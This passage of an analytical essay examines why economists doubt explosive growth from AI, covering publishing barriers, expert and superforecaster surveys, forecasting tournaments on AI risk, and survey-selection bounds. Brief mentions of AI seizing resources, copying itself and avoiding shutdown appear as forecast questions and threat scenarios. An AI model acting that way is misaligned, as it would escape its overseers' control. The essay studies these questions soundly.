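Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who has worked mostly on growth theory, describes the problem from experience in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*. Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper about economic growth and the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Audiences at conferences and seminars liked it, but journals rejected it seven times without sending it to reviewers. The editors of *Futures*, a journal that publishes research on the future, considered the topic outside its scope. When a journal finally sent the paper to reviewers, one complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec replies that nobody could measure the risk of extinction from past cases, and that in most circumstances even a very small risk would justify spending more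 on prevention.

This is only one paper, and it is about extinction, which editors may like even less than explosive growth. Good journals also reject most of what they receive, and economists whose papers were accepted easily have little reason to write about it. Work on transformative AI is hard to publish, but journals do accept some of it. One commenter on Growiec's post reports getting about ten papers on the subject through peer review, after many rejections. Growiec also mentions a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research and a warning about existential risk that Chad Jones of Stanford University published in a leading journal.

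Low forecasts are probably easier to publish because they can rest on existing data. Daron Acemoglu, for example, calculated in a 2024 paper that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Karger and colleagues report. He counted the tasks that existing AI could affect and judged that most were of low value or could not yet be automated reliably. The estimate assumes that AI will not become much more capable in the meantime, which is as speculative as assuming that it will. But reviewers can check data on today's tasks and not on those of future systems, so reviewers who insist on data will favour low forecasts even if they have nothing against high ones.

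Climate economics may be a precedent. An influential model by William Nordhaus estimates the fraction of world output lost as 0.00236 times the square of the warming since preindustrial times, in degrees Celsius. This gives a loss of about 2 percent at 3 degrees and 8.5 percent at 6 degrees, with no allowance for uncertainty or sudden collapse. Noy and Noy think such models badly understate the danger because economists prefer simple mathematics and are reluctant to use subjective estimates of extreme risks. The same habits could lead economists to underrate explosive growth, which is also absent from recent data. However, some of the sharpest critics of these climate models are famous economists, including Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz. The profession evidently tolerates attacks on mild forecasts, at least once a subject is well established.

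### Training, reputation and departure

Journals limit what economists write more than what they believe, but training could change their beliefs too. Students learn models fitted to a long period in which output per person in the richest countries grew fairly steadily, and they may come to treat any forecast of much faster growth as a sign of a mistake. That would be persuasion rather than selection, but it would still make the profession's agreement a poor guide if the lesson does not apply to AI.

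Economics also teaches that growth can accelerate. Trammell and Korinek have reviewed models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research. According to Karger and colleagues, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent if AI can broadly replace human labour. An economist who doubts that growth will explode can therefore use the same mathematics as one who expects it to, but reject one of the assumptions.

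Economists may also keep quiet for fear of sounding eccentric, but the evidence for this is thin. Growiec suspects that the idea of extinction frightens editors, but met no real hostility from live audiences. Noy and Noy cite a survey in which most economists wanted more risky and disruptive research. They think most economists have never heard the case for studying the far future, rather than heard and rejected it. Senior economists risk less by taking up subjects that journals dislike, so Noy and Noy suggest starting with those who edit journals and influence hiring.

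AI companies and institutes can also hire away the economists who take rapid progress most seriously. Korinek lists both his university and Anthropic as affiliations in the paper by Chan and colleagues. He was writing about the economics of AI in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the company can't have created his interest in it.

The effect of such moves on academic opinion depends on whether people give up their university posts. Suppose 200 academic economists study advanced AI and 60 of them expect explosive growth. If companies hire 20 of the 60 and they leave academia, the share of the remaining academics who expect explosive growth falls from 30 to 22 percent. If the 20 also keep their university posts, as Korinek has, the share stays at 30 percent.

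### What critics think economists overlook

Some critics, including a few economists, argue that the basic concepts of economics fail for AI that can do whatever an ambitious person can do. Economists divide the means of production into labour, which is people's work, and capital, which includes machines and buildings. Firms could buy and copy such an AI like a machine, but like a person it could learn new jobs, learn to use unfamiliar machines, invent things, and start and run companies. An economist who classes it as capital may imagine a better tool that makes workers more productive and leaves people in charge.

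The critics think this mistake hides a feedback loop. When the number of workers grows, wages need not fall in the long run, because a larger population also finds more work worth doing. Manufactured products usually become cheaper as producers make more of them and gain experience. AI with both properties would become cheaper as its numbers grew, without running out of valuable work. Firms would then build more of it, and could use AI to do the building. Some bacteria double their numbers in a day using sunlight and common materials, so self-copying factories could in principle grow far faster than any economy in history.

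Critics also object to how economists apply comparative advantage, the principle that two people can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from surgery. If she could start another copy of herself for a few cents, she would have little reason to pay him more than that. The principle would still hold, but the secretary might not earn enough to live on.

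Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, may also be a poor guide to how much AI changes the world, because a technology that transforms daily life adds little to GDP if it is very cheap. Standard models also assume that governments protect property and that people trade, but very capable AI might own capital, spend money on its own aims or simply take what it wants.

One argument is that if a forecast ignores ten important considerations, and each has a 60 percent chance of leaving the conclusion intact, the conclusion has only a 0.6 percent chance of surviving all ten. This argument is too strong, because the case for explosive growth is also a chain of assumptions, and the same calculation would make it look just as unlikely. Some of the neglected considerations might also cancel out. People in many other disciplines dismiss very advanced AI as well, which makes it less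 likely that economics training is the main cause of economists' scepticism.

### What economists know about slow change

Economists can accept that AI is improving and still have reasons to doubt that it will cause rapid growth. In the written explanations that Karger and colleagues collected, the most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Ageing populations, trade wars and lower immigration could also offset some of the gains from AI. Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth of 10 percent or more, since none has ever done so.

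Economists also know that the slowest part of an economy can hold back the rest. Suppose households spend 70 percent of their income on things AI can produce and 30 percent on things that need people, and want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes its products ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost 37 percent of what they did before, so incomes go 2.7 times as far. If AI makes them free, incomes still go only 3.3 times as far. Spread over 20 years, that last gain would add about 6 percent a year to growth, well short of an explosion.

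The limit exists only because AI can't do the other 30 percent. Critics define advanced AI as able to do that part too, so the two sides are often arguing about different kinds of AI. Even with such AI, firms would need time to build robots, obtain permits and win customers, and economists know a lot about how long these things take. That knowledge is less useful if AI systems manage the firms, because earlier technologies such as electric motors could not help redesign a factory.

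### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and AI experts from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 people in these two groups, and 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. After removing those who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, 27 of whom worked in the industry and 25 in policy research. Completion rates were much higher among superforecasters (38 of 54, or 70 percent) and the public (401 of 1,395, or 29 percent).

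Based on the recruitment figures, at most about 4 percent of the economists and between 1 and 2 percent of the industry staff finished the survey. It took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less likely to have published in leading journals than the full group invited. AI specialists made up 22 percent of the economists invited but 35 percent of those who took part, so they were almost twice as likely to respond as other economists.

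Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, but not for specialism. This probably has little effect on the averages. If AI specialists thought rapid progress 20 percent likely and the others 11 percent, giving the specialists their proper weight would lower the average from 14 to 13 percent. Any such bias would also make these economists less sceptical than the profession as a whole. The criteria for economists explicitly allowed for people with PhDs who work at AI companies, so leaving academia did not disqualify anyone.

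The survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, similar to those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and taxis can drive themselves anywhere a person could. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

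On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Their total of 61 percent for moderate or rapid progress was close to the totals for AI experts (62 percent), the public (59 percent) and superforecasters (55 percent). Respondents then forecast average annual US GDP growth, first based on their overall beliefs and then assuming the rapid scenario came true. The table gives the median for each group.

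| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth of 3.5 percent would be a substantial change. At the rapid scenario's growth rates, the US economy in 2050 would be a quarter larger than in the economists' overall forecast. But US growth averaged 4.1 percent between 1951 and 1973, and 30 percent is more than eight times 3.5 percent. Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist saw only a 10 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 7 percent.

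These answers did not have to pass peer review. If many economists privately expected explosive growth but kept it out of their papers, the survey should have found some sign of them, unless they declined to take part. Training in economics can't be the main explanation either, since members of the public expected growth only one percentage point higher than economists did for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. AI experts expected nearly two points more than economists, which is a real difference, but their forecasts were still much closer to the economists' than to forecasts of explosive growth.

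However, the survey may have pulled everyone's forecasts towards ordinary growth because it displayed historical data prominently. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views. Few industry staff responded, and those who expect the economy to transform within a few years may have been unwilling to spend eight hours on a questionnaire.

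### Effects of AI or pace of AI

In 2025, Tom Cunningham argued that disagreement about AI's economic effects is mostly about how fast AI will advance, not about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much each kind of disagreement adds to the spread of the forecasts. For both the overall and the rapid forecasts, respondents gave a range as well as a best guess. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's range, pooled the curves and divided the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

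The paper illustrates its method with two invented forecasters who roughly agree about the effects of rapid progress but not about its probability. One gives it a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. The table compares this example with the economists' actual forecasts for 2025–29.

| Source of the spread | Invented pair | Economists |
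|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 5% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 11% | 0.3% |

Among economists, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth contributes roughly 50 times as much to the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. The pattern is the same in forecasts for 2045–49 and in the AI experts' forecasts. But most of the spread comes from individual economists being unsure about growth in every scenario.

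This result arises partly because economists expect AI to have a small effect. In Karger and colleagues' method, the contribution of disagreement about the odds equals the variance of people's probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in average growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios. Their published figures imply a gap of about one percentage point. If the gap were ten points and economists disagreed about the odds as much as they do now, that contribution would be about 100 times as large and would exceed the current contribution of disagreement about effects. Cunningham's claim could therefore be true of people who all expect rapid progress to transform the economy, even though it is false of these economists.

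The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts economists' disagreement about which of those is likelier as disagreement about effects. A rough estimate based on the published medians suggests that this accounts for only one or two of the 16 points. Karger and colleagues also note that two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different machines. When respondents departed from a scenario's description, they usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. In the rapid scenario, this would remove some of what drives explosive growth.

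Even so, the results show that ignoring AI progress cannot be the only reason economists are sceptical. Those surveyed expected about as much progress by 2030 as the AI experts did. When they assumed rapid progress, their median growth forecast for 2045–49 rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, still far below the 30 percent that counts as explosive growth. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the rest. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a higher probability in February 2026, but their economic forecasts were similar.

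A more careful critic could say that economists accept the description of advanced AI without thinking through what it would do. The survey can't rule this out, because someone who hadn't thought it through would give the same answers as someone who had thought hard about bottlenecks. The written explanations are some evidence against it, since many economists gave specific reasons why capable AI would take a long time to raise output. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts had considered the same obstacles but expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh them. Some of these respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world.

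### Before and after studying the question

No study seems to have recorded what economists thought before and after they looked closely at the case for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues surveyed each person once. They let respondents revise forecasts that contradicted one another, but these revisions don't show the effect of new arguments. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same economists repeatedly, but any change in their answers could be a response to the news.

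Individual histories can't show whether economists are selected for scepticism. Growiec came to transformative AI through growth theory, so at least one specialist in the field's standard models ended up taking extreme outcomes seriously. But economists who found the subject unconvincing probably left no such account, as in Trammell's model.

Karger and colleagues' format could supply the missing data at little extra cost. Researchers could ask for forecasts at the start of the eight hours, give half the economists the best case for explosive growth and the other half the best case for bottlenecks, and ask again at the end. They would also need to persuade some of the other 96 percent to take part, perhaps by paying much more for a much shorter survey.

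## Tournaments that made believers and sceptics engage, and whose forecasts held up

Payment can keep people in a debate that, in Trammell's model, they would leave early. If an organiser pays a doubter to hear all the arguments, the change in her opinion measures how much they persuaded her. Suppose 5 percent of a group of outsiders and 60 percent of specialists accept a claim. If 50 percent of the outsiders accept it after studying the specialists' case, study explains most of the gap. If only 6 percent do, most of the gap comes from something that study doesn't change, such as temperament, assumptions about how the world works, or experience that specialists can't put into words.

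Changes in the outsiders' views matter most for this test. Specialists have usually heard the case already, so any change in their views mainly reflects the news or replies to the case.

The Forecasting Research Institute has organised two such projects. Both dealt mainly with the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the questions closest to takeoff speed were about economic growth.

### Four months of argument in 2022

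The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, first alone and then in teams that wrote up their arguments. The organisers advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, and offered prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for dates after 2030 would take too long to check, so the organisers instead rewarded people who accurately predicted what other participants would say.

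To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people applied, and analysts picked those with the most relevant publications and work history. In a breakdown of 80 of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on threats to humanity in general. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Any comparison of the two groups is therefore partly a comparison of people inside and outside that movement.

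Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the institute, gives median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. On one question, forecasters predicted when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. On another, they predicted when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn an old video game. The table combines these answers with the tournament's forecasts of AI risk, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

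| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Date of the system that passes four tests | 2060 | 2046 |

The groups disagreed by a factor of eight about extinction, but by only 14 years about the date of advanced AI. Few people answered some of these questions, and only five AI experts gave a forecast for Bostrom's announcement.

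Tournament participants also forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. That is half the rate usually called explosive, but several times the fastest growth the world economy has achieved. The institute repeated the question in an unpaid closing survey that many more people answered. The tournament column below covers only people who also took the closing survey.

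| Median chance of 15% growth by 2100 | During the tournament | Closing survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters' median hardly changed when the number of respondents more than doubled, but the AI experts' median fell from 25 to 5 percent, close to the superforecasters'. Participants had some choice about which questions to work on, so the five AI experts who forecast growth during the tournament may have been the ones who took very fast growth most seriously. If so, selection within the tournament produced much of the apparent disagreement. The drop could have other causes, since five people is a small sample and the closing survey did not reward accuracy.

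The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. The closing survey asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 and defined it by the same 15 percent growth. The median AI expert said 15 percent, but the group gave only 5 percent for that growth by 2100. An event can't be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so some of the experts must have contradicted themselves. The superforecasters were also inconsistent, but by less, with 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100. Someone could accurately quote 5, 15 or 25 percent from this one tournament as the AI experts' forecast of explosive growth.

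### Why so few minds changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had changed the other's views much after four months. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon embarrass them. In support, they say that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

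The overestimate fits De Cruz's warning about people who mostly talk to colleagues who agree with them. The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because even a sincere and careful believer who expects an intelligence explosion in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything extraordinary for 2025.

Limited engagement is a simpler explanation. Participants recalled that experts and superforecasters began to exchange views only after months of other work, when many had lost interest. They discussed dozens of questions, most unrelated to AI, and much of the discussion took place in written comment threads. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction, perhaps including "AI experts" who worked on things like robot arms. Another participant had spent so long among people impressed by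 AI that he was unprepared to meet intelligent people who thought recent progress was hype.

### Eight weeks with the strongest opponents

The institute designed its next project to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

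Before the discussions, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. They could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, the pair had to summarise each other's views and look for events that would change their minds.

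The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

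The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. The sceptics' median rose slightly but their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts for substantive reasons and four lowered them.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI, at a time when OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and politicians were starting to discuss regulation. One had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now expected AI to take control without causing a catastrophe of the kind defined, and one gave no reason. The sceptics' arguments can therefore explain at most half of these changes.

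Ignorance of the other side's case probably does not explain the remaining gap. In a closing survey, both groups listed the best arguments for high and low risk, and each side's account of its opponents' case largely matched what the opponents had written. If the sceptics had never heard the case for concern, 80 hours should have moved them by more than 0.02 percentage points. This suggests that study alone did not produce the concerned group's opinions, and that earlier differences between the groups contributed.

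For the follow-up, the institute chose sceptics who were still below 1 percent after four months of the tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. Suppose 80 forecasters had begun below 1 percent and the tournament had moved 20 of them above it. The follow-up would have recruited from the other 60 and found that argument had little effect. Its result is therefore better evidence about committed sceptics than about people hearing the case for the first time. Gates interviewed more newcomers and found more change in people's views, but mainly presented one side.

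One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, argued that the sceptics' resistance was still very informative, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to convince intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader also said that superforecasters had little to lose by moving from 0.1 to 2 or 3 percent, whereas people who work on AI safety would like to believe that their work is among the most important in history. The motives do differ, but the sceptics' refusal to move would be stronger evidence if the institute had picked superforecasters at random.

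### Agreement about powerful AI, disagreement about what follows

The two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, which many people outside the project doubt. The median sceptic put the probability at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent.

Their disagreement was largely about what would happen next. The concerned group's median chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year by 2070 was 43 percent, while the sceptics' was 2 percent. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 11.2 percent, below the concerned group's lowest of 15 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11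 sceptics answered "never".

These answers bear more directly on takeoff than the project's main question does. Concerned participants argued that human-level AI would speed up its own development, because firms could run it faster and more cheaply than they could employ researchers. Sceptics replied that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that firms take time to adopt anything new. Economists gave similar reasons for expecting modest growth. The gap of 405 years does not measure takeoff speed, because a person could expect AI to become vastly more intelligent within months and still think that humans would stay in charge.

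Forecasts of risk also cannot be used as forecasts of growth. Participants considered how growth above 15 percent by 2070 would affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The eight who expected lower risk reasoned that people must have learned to control AI if it was producing so much wealth.

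Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' particular disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

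A difference of that kind could produce selection, because in Trammell's model people who distrust long chains of reasoning would tend to leave early. One reader of the institute's summary objected that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be using theory to defend a conclusion they already held. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the precedents favour the other side. On that account, the belief leads to the style of argument. The institute could test these explanations by giving both groups a long argument about an unrelated subject.

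Personality may have mattered too. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which suggested to the institute that they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Dropout from the 2022 tournament partly fits this guess. About 51 percent of the experts left, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, who were used to spending months on odd questions as a hobby. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to entertain strange ideas.

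The groups also trusted different people. Of the events the follow-up considered, the typical sceptic would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds about AI risk, and the typical concerned participant would learn most from AI alignment researchers changing theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said their own forecasts would stay exactly the same even if three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates. People who defer to colleagues in this way can keep their group's opinions long after joining it, even if they joined by chance.

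In a related study by the institute, *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential risk experts, to find events that would change their forecasts of extinction. Superforecasters found concrete harms most informative, while experts also cared about whether AI had been successfully aligned. All the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the researchers could not separate the effects of opinion, professional training and forecasting skill. The earlier follow-up had a few exceptions to this pattern, including two experts among the sceptics and several concerned participants with strong forecasting records, but too few to compare.

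### Selection among superforecasters

Selection can affect even superforecasters, who seem neutral because they earned their title on questions that had nothing to do with AI. Some readers of the tournament's results pointed out that a generalist forecaster who becomes worried about AI may take a job in AI safety, and a later study would then count her as an expert.

Suppose 20 of 100 generalist forecasters (20 percent) and 15 of 30 AI specialists (50 percent) expect a fast takeoff. If ten of those 20 forecasters move into the AI field, the share falls to 11 percent among forecasters and rises to 63 percent among specialists. The gap grows from 30 to 51 percentage points without anyone changing their mind. Nobody seems to have counted how many forecasters have made this move.

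Skilled forecasters who take a special interest in AI can hold very different views from those in the tournament. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that included Sempere, put the chance of AGI at 31 percent by 2030 and 63 percent by 2050. The tournament's superforecasters had said 1 percent and 20.5 percent a few months earlier. Part of this difference comes from definitions, since Samotsvety asked about a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, and part may come from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released between the two forecasts. Still, what someone reports as the view of good forecasters will depend on which group they choose.

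The superforecasters in the tournament had also volunteered. Those who considered the subject ridiculous could have declined, which would make the group less sceptical than superforecasters in general. The loss of worried forecasters would make it more sceptical, and the relative size of the two effects is unknown.

### Scoring the forecasts

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares the groups on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth measure is whether an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest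 for school pupils. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. An Olympiad gold came about ten years before the superforecasters expected it (2035) and about five years before the experts did (2030). Developments up to late 2026 have made both forecasts look even more cautious. AI now solves research problems that had been open for decades, well before either group expected it to win that medal. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, as the tournament defined it, was 2060. That definition includes solving interview programming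 problems, and AI now does far harder programming. But the same system must also pass the Turing test and learn the video game, so success at programming doesn't settle the question.

The four results favour the experts, but they are far from independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours that view by only about two or four to one.

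Something other than expertise may explain why the AI experts did better. On climate technology, experts made larger errors than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while climate experts had predicted $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had predicted 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields, specialists expected more from the technology they studied than generalists did, as we would expect from AI Impacts' argument about optimistic experts. Optimism made the climate experts less accurate, but it helped the AI experts because AI happened to advance faster than almost anyone thought it would.

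Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and found almost no relationship between accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk by 2100. This is a reason to doubt claims that the best forecasters have shown AI to be safe, or dangerous. But the accuracy scores combined AI with hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and other subjects, so someone who understood AI unusually well but knew nothing about energy might get an average score. The test could therefore miss a link between accuracy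 about AI and beliefs about its future. It also compared accuracy with beliefs about risk rather than beliefs about takeoff.

### From benchmarks to takeoff

A forecaster can be right about how quickly AI improves and wrong about whether those improvements will speed up further improvement. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to fast progress followed by a fast takeoff, 20 percent to fast progress followed by a slow takeoff, and 60 percent to slow progress throughout. She then sees benchmark results that had a 25 percent chance if progress was fast and a 10 percent chance if it was slow, roughly the averages that the experts and superforecasters gave. Her probabilities for the two fast-progress scenarios should each rise from 20 to 31 percent, so the results don't help her judge whether fast progress would lead to a fast or a slow takeoff.

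The simple rules that beat individual forecasters are another example. A rule that extends current trends would score well until a fast takeoff began, then fail badly. A good record in ordinary years is weak evidence about a break from the trend, particularly when most of the scored questions concern slow changes or rare events.

Participants in the 2023 follow-up also expected most near-term results to leave their disagreement intact. Rosenberg and colleagues collected forecasts on dozens of possible events by 2030 and calculated how much each would narrow the gap between pairs of sceptical and concerned participants. Faster short-term economic growth would hardly change the gap. Progress in coding and in solving new mathematical problems would, if anything, widen it slightly for the typical pair. The question that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find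 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, mostly because the concerned group would worry less if nobody had found such abilities by 2030.

One of their questions relates much more closely to takeoff. It asks whether, by 2030, the computing needed to match the best AI on a leading benchmark will fall a hundredfold within one month. Most participants thought such a drop would mean that AI had found extraordinary ways to improve itself. The median concerned participant gave it a 16.5 percent chance. A group that predicted this correctly would deserve more trust about takeoff than one that correctly predicted an Olympiad medal. But a negative answer would not rule out a fast takeoff that starts in the 2030s, and the concerned group said they would then lower their estimate of catastrophe only from 25 to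 23 percent.

Results may persuade superforecasters more than arguments do. In 2022 their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts', but by 2026 superforecasters on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a slightly earlier date than its experts for AI that beats top professionals. The people and the milestones differ, so this comparison doesn't directly measure how anyone's views changed. It does fit what the sceptics said in 2023, that they would respond to demonstrations more than to theory. AI progress has supplied many demonstrations relevant to timelines, but the clearest demonstration of takeoff speed would be the start of a takeoff. People who wait for that may keep disagreeing with the theorists until it is too late for their forecasts to be useful.

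## How to correct for selection in both directions

Nobody can observe informed opinion about takeoff directly. But survey statisticians have long faced a simpler version of the problem, because most people who receive a questionnaire never return it. Their methods help separate what the answers show from what the analyst assumes about the people who didn't respond.

### Bounds that assume nothing

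The economist Charles Manski begins by assuming nothing about the people who did not answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed how to calculate bounds on a result despite missing answers. Suppose a fraction r of the people invited respond, a share p of the respondents hold a view, and a share q of the non-respondents hold it. The share among everyone invited is then rp + (1 − r)q. A survey measures r and p, but q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the lower bound is rp, if no non-respondent holds the view, and the upper bound is rp + (1 − r), if they all do.

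These bounds can be very wide. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 20 of the 25 who took part counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The share among all 182 could be anywhere from 11 percent, if none of the other 157 agree, to 97 percent, if all of them do. A larger study with the same response rate would not narrow this range. If 1,820 researchers were invited and 200 of the 250 participants held this view, the bounds would be the same. The bounds also cover only the researchers Field and colleagues chose to invite, and they concern a view about risk, not takeoff speed.

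*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this reasoning to a poll for the 2024 US presidential election. About 1.4 percent of the voters the pollsters called answered. The usual method put Donald Trump at 54.4 percent of the two-party vote, give or take 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't answer, the estimate was 50.1 percent, give or take 49.3 points. The 50.1 percent is the midpoint of the bounds, which minimizes the worst-case error. For Field's interviews, the midpoint is 54 percent, give or take 43 points.

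Most election polls are much more accurate than that, so pollsters can evidently make reasonable assumptions about people who don't answer. But pollsters can compare their past polls with election results, and there is no equivalent result for informed opinion on takeoff. The table shows how different assumptions narrow the range for Field's interviews.

| Assumed share of the 157 who hold the view | Share of all 182 |
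|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 11% to 97% |
| Between 30% and 70% | 37% to 71% |
| Between 40% and 80% | 45% to 80% |
| Exactly 80%, as among participants | 80% |

The interview data are the same in every row. A reader who quotes the 80 percent as the opinion of everyone invited is making the last row's assumption, probably without noticing.

### What reweighting can add

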